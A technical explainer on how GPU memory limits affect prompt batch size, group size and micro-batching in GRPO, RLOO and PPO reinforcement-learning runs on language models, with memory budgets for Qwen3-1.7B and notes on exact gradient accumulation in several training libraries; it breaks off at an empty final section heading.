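# How GPU memory limits on batch size and samples per prompt affect GRPO, RLOO and PPO experiments

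## What is sampled and averaged in one update?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own responses. The model responds to a prompt, such as a math problem, and a checking program or a second model gives the response a numerical score, called the reward. The training software then adjusts the model to make highly rewarded responses more likely. To fit a model to human preferences, laboratories use a reward model that imitates people's choices between answers. In mathematics and programming, where software can check the result, the reward is often 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

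Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the oldest of the three algorithms, trains a second network alongside the model to predict rewards. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) do without that network and compare several responses to the same prompt. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied RLOO to language models, and *DeepSeekMath* (DeepSeek, 2024) introduced GRPO.

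GRPO, RLOO and PPO all average over many responses before they change the model, since a single response is a poor guide to what the model should do more often. Large laboratories spread the work over many graphics processors (GPUs). On one or a few GPUs, memory runs out early, and experimenters often respond by using fewer prompts, fewer responses to each, or both. This may only slow learning, or it may leave the model worse in the end. It may also change which method does best, since an algorithm that wins with 16 responses per update might lose with 500. Published comparisons seldom settle these questions because they typically test PPO-style methods against GRPO at a single batch size, 512 in one case and 128 in another, as Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*.

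### One update from start to finish

The software draws P prompts from the dataset (the prompt batch), and the current model answers each one G times (the group size). The model picks its words partly at random, so the G responses differ. Papers also call a response a rollout, a completion or a trajectory. Each response gets a reward, and many set-ups subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the model that training began with.

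The next step is to compute the advantages. An advantage is usually the reward minus a baseline, an estimate of the reward the model could expect on that prompt anyway. The update aims to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The responses go through the model again to compute the gradient, which measures how a small change to each of the model's adjustable numbers would shift the probabilities in the wanted direction. The optimizer, usually AdamW, uses the gradient to change these numbers, and the changed model samples new responses.

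In its simplest form, the quantity that the software tries to lower is

loss = −(1/B) × Σ Aᵢ × log π(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The sum runs over the response batch, which contains B = P × G responses. Here yᵢ is a response, xᵢ is its prompt, Aᵢ is its advantage, and π(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to that response. Notation differs between papers. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) contains this loss for RLOO but uses B for the number of prompts, and Ahmadian and colleagues write k for the group size.

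In its original form, GRPO averages over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each response, then over the responses. A token in a 1,000-token answer therefore counts a tenth as much as a token in a 100-token answer. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that this division by length gives long wrong answers a weaker penalty per token than short wrong ones, which pushes the model toward longer wrong answers. *DAPO* (2025), a large-scale recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, averages over all tokens in a group at once, so each has the same weight.

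### Four numbers called "batch size"

Suppose an experimenter uses one fixed version of the model to sample 4 responses to each of 8 prompts. These 32 responses are the rollout batch. If all 32 go into a single update, that update uses P = 8 prompts, G = 4 responses per prompt and B = 32 responses in total.

If the GPU doesn't have enough memory to compute the gradient for 32 responses at once, the experimenter can split them into 16 micro-batches of 2 responses each. In this method, called gradient accumulation, the software adds up the gradients from all 16 micro-batches before the optimizer takes one step.

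The experimenter can also split the 32 responses from one sampling round into two optimizer steps of 16 each. The rollout batch is still 32, but B, the number of responses used in each step, drops to 16, and P drops to 4 if the groups stay whole. A paper could truthfully report this run's batch size as 8 (prompts sampled), 32 (responses sampled), 16 (responses per optimizer step) or 2 (responses on the GPU together).

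When a rollout batch is split across several updates, the later updates train the model on responses generated by a slightly older version. PPO and GRPO correct for this with the ratio of a token's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated it. They also clip this ratio, commonly at 0.8 and 1.2, which removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has moved that far. For example, a token with an initial probability of 0.01 and a positive advantage gets no further push above 0.012. When each rollout batch is used for only one update, the ratio is always 1 and clipping has no effect.

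*Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) lists a GRPO run with 64 prompts and 8 responses per prompt, which gives 512 responses per sampling round. With a training batch of 128, each round provides four updates. In the mathematics runs of Wei and colleagues, each round produces 2B responses for two updates of size B. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) uses 24 prompts with 8 responses each, or 192 responses. This matches the training batch from 24 GPUs that each process one response at a time and accumulate gradients over 8 passes.

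*SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) reports a training batch of 256 prompts, a group size of 8, a "mini-batch" of 64 and a micro-batch of 8 per GPU, but does not specify whether the mini-batch counts prompts or responses. Each round of 2,048 responses feeds four updates of 512 responses if it counts prompts, or 32 updates of 64 responses if it counts responses. These are quite different experiments, and anyone reproducing the run on a smaller machine would need to know which one it was.

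### Four ways to compute the advantage

The algorithms differ mostly in the baseline. For example, a prompt might have four responses, only one of them right, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. In the table, r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the whole group's rewards. Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", is Liu and colleagues' variant of GRPO.

| Method | Advantage of response i | Right response | Each wrong response |
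|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | rᵢ − mean reward of the other G − 1 responses | 1 | −0.33 |
| Dr. GRPO | rᵢ − r̄ | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | (rᵢ − r̄) / σ | 1.73 | −0.58 |

RLOO compares the right response with three failures, whose mean reward is 0, so its advantage is 1. It compares each wrong response with one success and two failures, whose mean is 1/3, so the advantage is −1/3. Both GRPO variants subtract the group mean of 1/4 from every reward, which gives 0.75 and −0.25. GRPO then divides by σ = √(1/4 × 3/4) ≈ 0.43, which gives about 1.73 and −0.58. Some software computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in the denominator instead of G, which makes σ 0.5 and the advantages 1.5 and −0.5. The difference is negligible at G = 64 but not at G = 4.

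The RLOO advantage always equals G/(G − 1) times the Dr. GRPO advantage. This factor is 4/3 in the example, 2 for pairs and slightly more than 1 for large groups. With G fixed, the factor is the same for every response in the batch, so it changes only the magnitude of the gradient, and AdamW is largely insensitive to that change.

In GRPO, dividing by σ gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong, because σ is small for those prompts. Liu and colleagues consider this a bias, so they drop the division. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe the three methods as different ways of handling the group's standard deviation: GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards groups where it is zero. In those groups every response earned the same reward, so every advantage is zero under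 all three formulas in the table.

PPO gets its baseline from the critic, the second network. The critic reads the prompt and the response so far and predicts the reward still to come. In the simplest case, with one reward r at the end and no discounting, the advantage at token t is

Aₜ = r − V(sₜ)

where sₜ is the text up to that point and V(sₜ) the critic's prediction. Most implementations use a more general formula, generalized advantage estimation. At each token it computes a surprise, δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), which is the reward received at that token plus the (discounted) new prediction minus the old one, and then adds up the surprises from t onwards:

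Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ is usually 1 for language models, and λ ranges from 0 to 1. When both are 1, the formula reduces to the simple case above. Lower values of λ rely more on the critic's predictions, which typically makes the advantages less noisy but more affected by the critic's errors.

PPO can assign different advantages to different tokens of a response, while GRPO and RLOO give every token in a response the same advantage. According to Wei and colleagues, GRPO requires more than one response per prompt (G > 1), while PPO can run with G = 1 and use the whole response batch for different prompts. However, PPO has to train and store the critic. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO often uses far more responses per prompt than PPO because it computes advantages only by comparing responses to the same prompt.

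### Large runs and single-GPU runs

The large-scale examples are DeepSeekMath, DAPO and *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers at Zhongguancun Academy published the whole recipe, including two sampling scales they tried. Among the smaller experiments, *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) used four A100 GPUs for models of up to 8 billion parameters. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) used a single H200 with 141 GB of memory, and *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (Yadav, Yadav and Goyal, 2026) used a single 40 GB A100.

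| Run | Prompts sampled | Responses per prompt (G) | Responses sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | 16 or 1,024 | 64 | 1,024 or 65,536 |
| *DAPO* | 512 | 16 | 8,192 |
| *ZGCM-1*, larger scale | 384 | 8 | up to 3,072 |
| *ZGCM-1*, smaller scale | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| *Rethinking GRPO*, four GPUs | 9 | 8 | 72 |
| Yadav and colleagues, easier problems, one GPU | 8 to 12 | 4 | 32 to 48 |
| *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR*, one GPU | 4 | 4 | 16 |
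| Yadav and colleagues, harder problems, one GPU | 3 to 5 | 4 | 12 to 20 |

The DeepSeekMath row has two readings because the paper reports "training batch size is 1024" without a unit. The DAPO figure of 8,192 responses is a rollout batch, which the software splits into 16 updates of 512 responses each. The two ZGCM-1 scales show what a well-equipped team thought worth trying. The model's published benchmark scores come from a checkpoint that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so they are not evidence of how well either scale worked.

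Groups of 2 to 8 are common on a single GPU, but a small group doesn't necessarily mean limited hardware. Ahmadian and colleagues ran RLOO with groups of 2 and 4 on models of about 7 billion parameters, and the larger ZGCM-1 scale has groups of only 8. The H200 run has 192 times fewer responses than that scale, mostly because it has 96 times fewer prompts, while its groups are half the size. Compared with DeepSeekMath, its groups are 16 times smaller, but it has only 4 times fewer prompts if DeepSeekMath's 1,024 counts responses. Two runs with the same small B may therefore have reduced prompts and group size by different amounts.

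Unusually, Yadav and colleagues give the reason for their batch sizes, which they call "memory-driven". They kept G at 4 and used fewer prompts for larger models. On MATH, a set of competition problems, each update used 20 responses for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 16 for the 1.5-billion one and 12 for the 3-billion one. On the easier GSM8K problems, with a shorter limit on response length, the figures were 48, 40 and 32, partly because those runs accumulated gradients over two micro-batches. They did not accumulate gradients on MATH, so memory limited the size of the whole update as well as the micro-batch.

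## What uses GPU memory, and which setting reduces it?

Part of a run's memory use depends only on the size of the model, so sampling fewer responses doesn't reduce it. The rest grows with the number of tokens on the GPU at one time. A smaller batch therefore fixes only some out-of-memory errors.

The figures below are for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. Its configuration file on Hugging Face lists 28 layers, 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, a hidden size of 2,048, an inner layer width of 6,144 and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. This gives about 1.72 billion weights, the adjustable numbers in the model. Here, 1 GB is a billion bytes.

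### Memory that depends on the model

Each weight usually takes 2 bytes, so the model's weights take 3.4 GB. The gradient has one number for every weight that training changes, so training the whole model takes another 3.4 GB. AdamW also keeps two running averages for each trained weight, one of the recent gradients and one of their squares. These averages, known as Adam's two moments, usually take 4 bytes each, for a total of 13.8 GB, four times as much as the weights. *GRPO VRAM Requirements For the GPU Poor* (Schoeninger, 2025) uses the same byte counts as a rule of thumb.

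Many set-ups also keep a master copy of the weights at 4 bytes each, because 2-byte numbers are too coarse to register very small updates. This copy adds 6.9 GB. 8-bit AdamW stores each moment in about one byte, which would cut the memory for the moments from 13.8 GB to about 3.4 GB.

Runs that penalize the model for drifting from its starting point need a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. It has no gradients or moments, so it takes only 3.4 GB. Setting the penalty's coefficient (beta) to zero removes the reference model, according to Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation*. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* lists zero as the default in TRL, the company's training library.

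LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. With rank-32 matrices on every attention and feed-forward layer of Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA trains about 35 million parameters, equal to 2% of the model's original count. The frozen weights still take 3.4 GB, but the added weights, their gradients and their optimizer moments take only 0.4 GB in total. Full fine-tuning needs 17.2 GB for gradients and moments.

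### Memory that grows with the number of tokens

While the model generates a response, each new token attends to all the earlier ones. To avoid recomputing them, the software stores two vectors per token in every layer, a key and a value. This store is the key-value cache, and its size per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

For Qwen3-1.7B, the KV cache takes 2 × 28 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 114,688 bytes per token. With a 256-token prompt, a 1,024-token response needs 0.15 GB and a 16,384-token response needs 1.9 GB. The total grows with length and with the number of responses generated at once. Micro-batch size doesn't affect it, because generation finishes before the backward pass starts.

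The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations. With gradient checkpointing, which TRL turns on by default, the software keeps one vector of 2,048 numbers per layer for each token and recomputes the rest as needed. For this model, that takes 28 × 2,048 × 2 = 114,688 bytes per token, which happens to be the same as the cache. Without checkpointing, the three widest vectors in each layer would add about 1 MB per token. According to Schoeninger, checkpointing slows training by 20–30%.

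The logits are often larger than either. At each position the model outputs one score for every token in its vocabulary, and the table of these scores takes

tokens × vocabulary size × bytes per number

For each token in a response, Qwen3-1.7B outputs 151,936 scores of 2 bytes each, or 303,872 bytes, so a 1,024-token response needs 0.31 GB. The backward pass then computes a gradient of the same size, bringing the total to 0.62 GB. Software that converts the scores to 4-byte numbers needs about twice that.

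Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage* reports that processing the logits in chunks, so that the full table is never in memory at once, cut peak memory by about 30% when training this same model on a single GPU. The test used supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from fixed example answers, and the chunking option belongs to TRL's trainer for that method. For GRPO, the guide recommends Liger, a package of memory-saving GPU routines.

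*Stop Guessing* (Kundu, 2026) includes an error message from a GRPO run on Gemma 3 1B that ran out of memory while computing the logits. The run tried to allocate 6.01 GiB on a 22 GiB card with 2.72 GiB free. Kundu estimates activation memory as batch × length × hidden size × layers × 2 bytes, which gives about 0.3 GB for the settings that failed. The formula omits vocabulary size, so it doesn't count the memory needed for the logits.

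| Item | Size for Qwen3-1.7B | Grows with | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3.4 GB | neither batch nor length | a smaller model, or fewer bits per weight |
| Gradients | 3.4 GB | neither | LoRA |
| Adam's moments | 13.8 GB | neither | LoRA, 8-bit AdamW |
| Reference model | 3.4 GB | neither | beta = 0 |
| PPO's critic, fully trained | 20.6 GB | neither | LoRA, or an algorithm without a critic |
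| Key-value cache | 0.11 MB per token | responses generated at once, length | generating fewer at once |
| Activations, with checkpointing | 0.11 MB per token | micro-batch, length | a smaller micro-batch |
| Logits and their gradient | 0.61 MB per response token | micro-batch, length | a smaller micro-batch, chunking |

### A full budget on a 24 GB card

Suppose the experimenter trains Qwen3-1.7B on 256-token prompts and responses of up to 1,024 tokens, with checkpointing and no reference model. The micro-batch and the group size are both 8, TRL's defaults. In the backward pass, each response uses 0.15 GB for activations and 0.62 GB for the logits and their gradient, or 0.77 GB in total.

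Generation also uses GPU memory. Many experimenters generate text with vLLM, which is much faster than ordinary training software. According to Hugging Face's *vLLM Integration*, TRL runs vLLM on the same GPU as training by default, and vLLM reserves a set share of the GPU's memory for its own copy of the weights and its cache. The default share is 0.3, or 7.2 GB here. The full fine-tuning runs in the table don't use vLLM because it doesn't fit.

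| GB on a 24 GB card | GRPO or RLOO, full | GRPO or RLOO, LoRA | PPO, full | PPO, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, gradients and moments | 20.6 | 3.9 | 20.6 | 3.9 |
| Critic, gradients and moments | – | – | 20.6 | 3.9 |
| vLLM's share | – | 7.2 | – | 7.2 |
| Left for the backward pass | 3.4 | 12.9 | none | 9.1 |
| Responses that fit in one micro-batch | 4 | 16 | 0 | 11 |

For GRPO with full fine-tuning, vLLM is the first setting to fail. The model, its gradients and its optimizer moments take 20.6 GB, and vLLM's copy of the weights alone would bring the total to just over the 24 GB limit. Lowering vLLM's share of memory or using a smaller group can't fix this. Adding a master copy of the weights at 4 bytes per parameter instead would bring the total to 27.5 GB before the model generates anything.

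Without vLLM, the run generates responses with the training weights, which is slower. The cache for 8 responses takes 1.2 GB, which fits. The run then fails in the backward pass, where 8 responses need 6.2 GB and only 3.4 GB is left. Four responses should fit with 0.3 GB to spare, but real runs need more slack. On Schoeninger's 16 GB laptop, for example, the error message lists 2.41 GiB that PyTorch had reserved but wasn't using. Two responses are safer, for a total of 22.2 GB.

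Gradient accumulation can make up for such a small micro-batch, but it doesn't shrink the cache, because by default TRL generates all the responses for an update in one batch. With a micro-batch of 2 and 32 accumulation steps, that batch has 64 responses and needs 9.4 GB of cache. Only 6.8 GB is free, even if the software clears the gradients first. The run would fail during generation, although its backward pass fits comfortably, unless the experimenter lowered TRL's separate setting for the generation batch.

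With LoRA, the default micro-batch of 8 brings total memory use to 17.2 GB, including vLLM, which has room to cache up to 25 full-length responses at once. If the run samples more than that, vLLM queues the rest, so a larger group mostly makes the run take longer.

With LoRA, response length is the first thing to exhaust GPU memory. At 4,096 tokens, each response takes 3.0 GB in the backward pass, including 2.5 GB for logits and their gradient. Only 4 responses fit at once, so the default micro-batch of 8 runs out of memory.

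vLLM's share can also be the culprit when the batch is already as small as it can get. Unsloth's *Memory Efficient RL* contains tests of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a T4, a GPU with about 16 GB, with 2 responses per prompt. With vLLM's share at 0.9 or 0.8, not even a batch of 1 fit. At 0.7 the run trained, though Unsloth warns that a slightly longer input would have crashed it.

Unsloth's remedy, called Standby, lets generation and training use the same memory in turn. With Standby on, the run worked at a share of 0.95. Unsloth ran these tests on its own product, but the result is plausible because generation and the backward pass never happen at the same moment. TRL's similar option, sleep mode, moves vLLM's weights and cache to the computer's main memory during the update. In the LoRA budget above, this would free up to 7.2 GB and raise the largest micro-batch from 16 to about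 26.

### Why PPO runs out first

PPO's critic is commonly a language model the same size as the one being trained, with an output layer that predicts a single number per token. Training it fully takes another 20.6 GB for its weights, gradients and moments. Together the two models take 41.3 GB before either processes a token, so they can't fit on a 24 GB card at any batch size. *DeepSeekMath* lists lower memory use than PPO as one of GRPO's advantages.

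PPO often needs additional models. Training on human preferences requires a reward model to score the responses, and a drift penalty requires a reference model. At the same size, each would add 3.4 GB. For math answers, a program can do the scoring instead, and it uses almost no GPU memory.

PPO fits in GPU memory when both the policy and the critic use LoRA. The critic's frozen weights and its small trained matrices take 3.9 GB, which cuts the largest micro-batch from 16 responses to 11. If the critic shared the policy's frozen weights and trained only its own added matrices, it would need only about 0.4 GB.

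The critic's activations are less of a problem because the software can run the two backward passes one after the other. The critic also has no table of logits, so an older tuning guide for verl, an open-source library for large training runs, says the critic's micro-batch can be larger than the model's.

PPO can run with a single response per prompt, but that doesn't free up the memory its critic needs. Sixteen responses to 16 prompts take as much memory as 16 responses to one prompt, apart from any savings on a shared prompt. Comparing PPO with GRPO on the same card therefore means giving up something for PPO, such as model size, full fine-tuning or speed. Giving PPO fewer responses per update would mix the effect of the algorithm with the effect of batch size.

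### How a memory limit turns into a smaller group

The formulas above don't include the group size G, because memory depends on how many responses the software generates at once and how many go through the backward pass together. A group of 64 can go through the backward pass one response at a time. When a memory limit leads experimenters to use a smaller group, the reason is usually the training library's rules or the advice they follow.

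Schoeninger's guide from early 2025 recommends staying at 4 responses per prompt until developers fix a memory bottleneck in TRL. Its example code uses a batch size of 1 with 4 responses per prompt, which means the batch size counted prompts. Even the smallest batch therefore put all 4 responses on the GPU, so the only way to make the micro-batch smaller was to reduce G, the number of responses per prompt.

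Unsloth, a library built for training on small GPUs, had a similar rule until late 2025. In Unsloth's GitHub issue 3572 (2025), a user describes setting a micro-batch of 1 and a group size of 32 on a single GPU. Unsloth raised the micro-batch to 32 to match the group, and training ran out of memory. The user said this made large groups "practically unusable".

The same user was puzzled by a developer's earlier advice to lower the group size to 6 and accumulate gradients over 4 steps, which would supposedly still give 12 responses per prompt. The user was right to be puzzled, because accumulating over more groups of 6 only adds responses to other prompts, and each response is still compared with just five others.

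Twelve days after the report, Unsloth adopted a change by mmathew23 that lets a group spread over several micro-batches. Unsloth now raises the micro-batch size only if the number of responses per update isn't a multiple of the group size G and the user hasn't set the generation batch size separately. A micro-batch size of 1 with a group of 32 and one accumulation step would still trigger the increase. With 32 accumulation steps, Unsloth can process the same group one response at a time.

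Unsloth's documentation is partly out of date. A copy from May 2026 still states that a batch smaller than the group size "will default to" the group size, but one of its worked examples uses a micro-batch of 3 with groups of 4, so some groups are split across micro-batches. The startup log is more reliable because Unsloth prints a warning when it changes the batch size.

According to its mid-2026 documentation, TRL requires only that the number of GPUs × micro-batch × accumulation steps be a multiple of the group size, G. One Hugging Face recipe uses groups of 16 and a micro-batch of 4 on a single device, so each group spans four micro-batches. TRL's default of one accumulation step can still mislead a user with little memory into lowering G. For example, a micro-batch of 2 with groups of 8 on one GPU breaks the rule. Either raising accumulation to 4 or lowering G to 2 fixes this with the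 micro-batch still at 2, but lowering G also changes the advantages.

The documentation of Oumi, another training library, has a stricter rule that the number of GPUs × micro-batch must be a multiple of G, with no mention of accumulation. Taken literally, this means the micro-batch of a single-GPU run must contain at least one whole group. In its guide of November 2025, verl has separate settings for the number of prompts, the number of responses to each prompt, and the number of responses each GPU processes at once. A user who runs out of memory in the backward pass can lower the last of these without changing the group size.

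Experimenters may follow advice to shrink groups even where the software allows large ones. Kundu ranks reducing the number of responses per prompt as the second most effective fix for an out-of-memory error, behind reducing vLLM's share of GPU memory. To fix the failed Gemma run, he cut both the group size and the micro-batch from 4 to 2, doubled the accumulation steps, halved the maximum length and reduced vLLM's share from 0.6 to 0.5.

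Kundu describes the result as the "same effective batch size, similar training dynamics". Each update still uses 4 responses, but the original settings compared four responses to one prompt, and the new ones compare two responses to each of two prompts. A micro-batch of 2 with two accumulation steps would have allowed a group of 4 under Unsloth's relaxed rule. Since Kundu changed everything at once, his fix gives no evidence that the smaller group was necessary.

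## Can memory be saved without changing the update?

Several memory-saving settings leave the gradient unchanged and only slow training down. Others change what the model learns from, and the software doesn't always warn the user. In the table, "none" means no effect apart from rounding errors.

| Setting | Effect on the update |
|---|---|
| Gradient checkpointing | none |
| Smaller micro-batch, more accumulation steps | none, under the conditions below |
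| Generating the responses in several rounds | none, if every response runs to its end |
| Computing the logits in chunks | none |
| Emptying the inference engine during the update | none |
| 8-bit AdamW | same gradient, slightly different step |
| LoRA | trains only the added matrices |
| Beta = 0 | removes the drift penalty from the loss |
| Shorter length limit | cuts off long responses, which often lose their reward |
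| Training on selected responses | changes the weight of prompts and responses |
| Smaller group or fewer prompts | makes the gradient noisier |

### When gradient accumulation is exact

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so processing 64 responses together or in 32 pairs gives the same gradient. The running total of the gradients takes 3.4 GB for Qwen3-1.7B, regardless of the number of pairs. The responses not being processed are stored as lists of token IDs, and 64 of them take less than 1 MB.

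The total matches the full-batch gradient only if the weights stay the same until the last micro-batch is done. verl's documentation page *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* explains that the micro-batch settings only prevent out-of-memory errors and "should not change algorithmic/convergence behavior". The similarly named mini-batch setting, however, divides the sampled responses into separate optimizer updates. Lowering it to save memory produces more and smaller updates, most of them on responses from a slightly older model. Hugging Face notes that the same thing happens in TRL when the number of steps per generation exceeds the number of accumulation steps. By default the two are equal.

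The software must also compute the advantages before it splits the group. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, Dr. GRPO's advantages are 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. If the software computed them within pairs instead, they would be 0.5, −0.5, 0 and 0, and two of the wrong answers would drop out of the update. RLOO has the same problem. PPO doesn't, because its baseline comes from the critic, but many PPO programs rescale the advantages using their mean and standard deviation, which must then come from the whole batch.

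The last condition concerns the number that the loss is divided by, and it is the easiest to get wrong. NVIDIA's *Loss functions in NeMo RL*, part of the documentation for the company's reinforcement learning library, has an example with 16 tokens, 10 in one micro-batch and 6 in the other. Suppose the 10 tokens are a right answer and the 6 are a wrong answer to the same prompt, so that GRPO's advantages are 1 and −1. Let u be the average gradient of the log-probability per token in the right answer, and v the same for the wrong one. Averaging over all 16 tokens moves the model in the direction

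(10u − 6v) / 16 = 0.625u − 0.375v

Averaging within each micro-batch, and then over the two micro-batches, gives

(10u/10 − 6v/6) / 2 = 0.5u − 0.5v

AdamW can largely make up for a constant factor, but not for this difference, because the two results point in different directions. The gap grows as the answers differ more in length. If the answers had 1,000 and 100 tokens, each token would have a weight of 1/1,100 in the full batch. With separate averages, each token would have a weight of 1/2,000 in the long answer and 1/200 in the short one.

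Because of this mistake, an experimenter who reduced the micro-batch to one response to save memory would unknowingly change the loss from DAPO's average over all tokens to the original GRPO average over each response. That brings back the weak penalty on long wrong answers that Liu and colleagues criticized.

The original GRPO loss and Dr. GRPO's are less sensitive to how responses are split into micro-batches. GRPO divides each response's loss by its own length and Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, so the lengths of the other responses don't affect a response's weight. Averaging by micro-batch is then correct as long as every micro-batch contains the same number of responses, but not if, say, one contains five and the other three.

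NeMo RL avoids the problem by counting the tokens in the whole batch, or the responses if the loss averages by response, before it computes any loss. It then divides each micro-batch's summed loss by that count and adds up the results. In the example, it divides both sums by 16. NVIDIA includes a short test that computes the loss both ways and checks that the results agree. Comparing the gradients from a saved batch at micro-batch sizes of 1 and 8 would show whether another library gets this right.

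TRL's default loss ("dapo") divides by the number of active tokens in the batch, according to Hugging Face. verl also averages over tokens by default. The general trainer underneath TRL can also pass the token count across all micro-batches to a loss function. Hugging Face explains that if a custom loss function doesn't accept that count, the trainer divides by the number of accumulation steps instead. A loss written as a token average then has the error described above.

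TRL also offers a "bnpo" loss. *Loss Types*, in the documentation for the training library SWIFT, describes BNPO as similar to DAPO, except that DAPO counts tokens across all processes (usually one per GPU). Results with BNPO may therefore depend on how the software divides the batch.

### Generating the responses in rounds

Gradient accumulation alone doesn't shrink the key-value cache, which depends on how many responses are generated at once. In the 24 GB example with full fine-tuning, lowering TRL's generation batch from 64 responses to 16 would reduce the cache from 9.4 GB, which didn't fit, to 2.3 GB. TRL would then run four rounds of generation and backward passes before each optimizer step. The gradients have to stay in memory between rounds, which leaves 3.4 GB free, enough for the smaller cache. The update stays the same only if the token count in the loss covers all four rounds.

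Each of these rounds must contain whole groups, so this works for groups of up to 16. Larger groups have to be split during generation. *Infinite Sampling* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this by generating a few responses at a time, called a micro-group. The software keeps the prompt's cache throughout and reuses the rest of the cache memory for the next micro-group. It stores the rewards until the whole group is complete, subtracts the full group's mean from each, and only then runs the backward passes in equal micro-batches. This satisfies the conditions for exact accumulation.

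Wang and colleagues measured memory on Qwen3-1.7B with a group of 32 responses of up to 1,024 tokens each. Memory peaked at 21.55 GB when generating all 32 at once and at 10.64 GB when generating one at a time. With ordinary generation, memory grew almost in proportion to the group size, while with micro-groups it stayed nearly constant as the group grew from 8 to 32 responses.

The saving is 0.35 GB for each of the 31 responses no longer in memory. A cache for 1,024 tokens at 2 bytes per value takes only 0.12 GB, so the software in this test must have used memory for other things as well. A program that used less memory to begin with would save less.

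However, generation takes more steps, where each step produces one token for every response in the micro-group. The table shows how many steps Qwen3-1.7B needed to generate a group of 32 responses in micro-groups of 4, under four schedules that Wang and colleagues compared.

| Schedule | GSM8K, steps | GSM8K, mean length | MATH, steps | MATH, mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One micro-group after another | 3,250 | 186 | 7,005 | 602 |
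| Fixed slots | 2,467 | 186 | 6,098 | 602 |
| Fixed slots, with length prediction | 1,770 | 186 | 5,203 | 602 |
| Dynamic slots | 748 | 72 | 1,395 | 143 |

When micro-groups run one after another, short responses wait for the longest of the four. With fixed slots, each of the GPU's four slots generates eight responses in a row, starting each as soon as the previous one ends. The third schedule first samples 16 tokens of every response, and a small model uses them to predict how long each response will be. The software uses these predictions to balance the slots and, whenever a slot is free, to start the waiting response with the shortest predicted length. Most of the gain comes from picking the shortest, which by itself reduces the GSM8K figure to 1,775 steps.

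Wang and colleagues measure their speed-ups, of up to 45%, against the slowest of these schedules. Generating the whole group at once takes at most 1,024 steps, the token limit, though they don't give the actual count. Even the third schedule therefore takes at least 1.7 times as many steps on GSM8K and 5 times as many on MATH. Generating one response at a time, as the 10.64 GB figure assumes, would take about 6,000 steps on GSM8K and 19,000 on MATH. The true slowdown is unknown, because a step with 4 responses is somewhat quicker than one with 32 and there are no measurements in seconds.

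Fixed slots don't change what the model samples, because the software finishes all 32 responses it starts and the order in which they finish doesn't affect their contents. With dynamic slots, the mean response length on GSM8K falls from 186 tokens to 72, and for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model it falls to 21. Wang and colleagues attribute this to short responses finishing sooner and so taking up more of the 32 places. They warn against this schedule because the result is no longer a fair sample of the model's responses, and training on it would favor whatever the model does in short answers. They measured memory and steps but didn't train models to compare accuracy.

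Users of vLLM already have much of this, since its queue starts a waiting response as soon as space becomes free and finishes every response. TRL and verl both use vLLM for GRPO, although Wang and colleagues describe this kind of batching as not directly usable in GRPO because it was designed for unrelated requests. The trainer collects the responses into groups afterwards, so the queue doesn't have to track which group each one belongs to.

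Switching to vLLM can affect the update, however. Its arithmetic differs slightly from the training software's, so the responses come from a slightly different model than the one being trained. By default, TRL corrects for this with a ratio of the probabilities computed by the two programs, much like the ratio in PPO. The mismatch exists whether the responses are generated in one round or several.

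### Logits in chunks and an engine that sleeps

Chunking the logits is exact because the loss at each position depends only on that position's logits. The software computes the logits for a few hundred tokens at a time, calculates their loss, discards them, and recomputes them in the backward pass. Hugging Face describes its version for supervised fine-tuning as the "same math" and reports that training takes about as long as without chunking, or slightly less. That version doesn't work with LoRA.

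For Qwen3-1.7B, a chunk of 256 tokens needs 0.16 GB however many responses are in the micro-batch. In the 24 GB example with full fine-tuning, chunking would raise the largest micro-batch from 4 responses to about 20 if GRPO's loss used chunks in the same way. An experimenter short of memory might try chunking first, because it can also reduce the number of accumulation steps.

Freeing GPU memory held by the inference engine during the update, as TRL's sleep mode and Unsloth's Standby do, also leaves the update unchanged. The KV cache is useless after an optimizer step anyway, because the new weights would produce different keys and values.

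Hugging Face warns that waking vLLM from sleep mode takes some time because the weights have to move back to the GPU. Unsloth found a slowdown of less than 1% with its Standby feature, which avoids that transfer because generation and training share one copy of the weights. In its test on a T4 with vLLM's share of memory at 0.7, the run completed 28 steps in 39 minutes without Standby and 29 steps in 40 minutes with it. Peak memory fell from about 15.1 to 13 GiB. TRL leaves sleep mode off by default, so a user can run out of memory while vLLM holds several gigabytes it isn't using.

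### Training on selected responses

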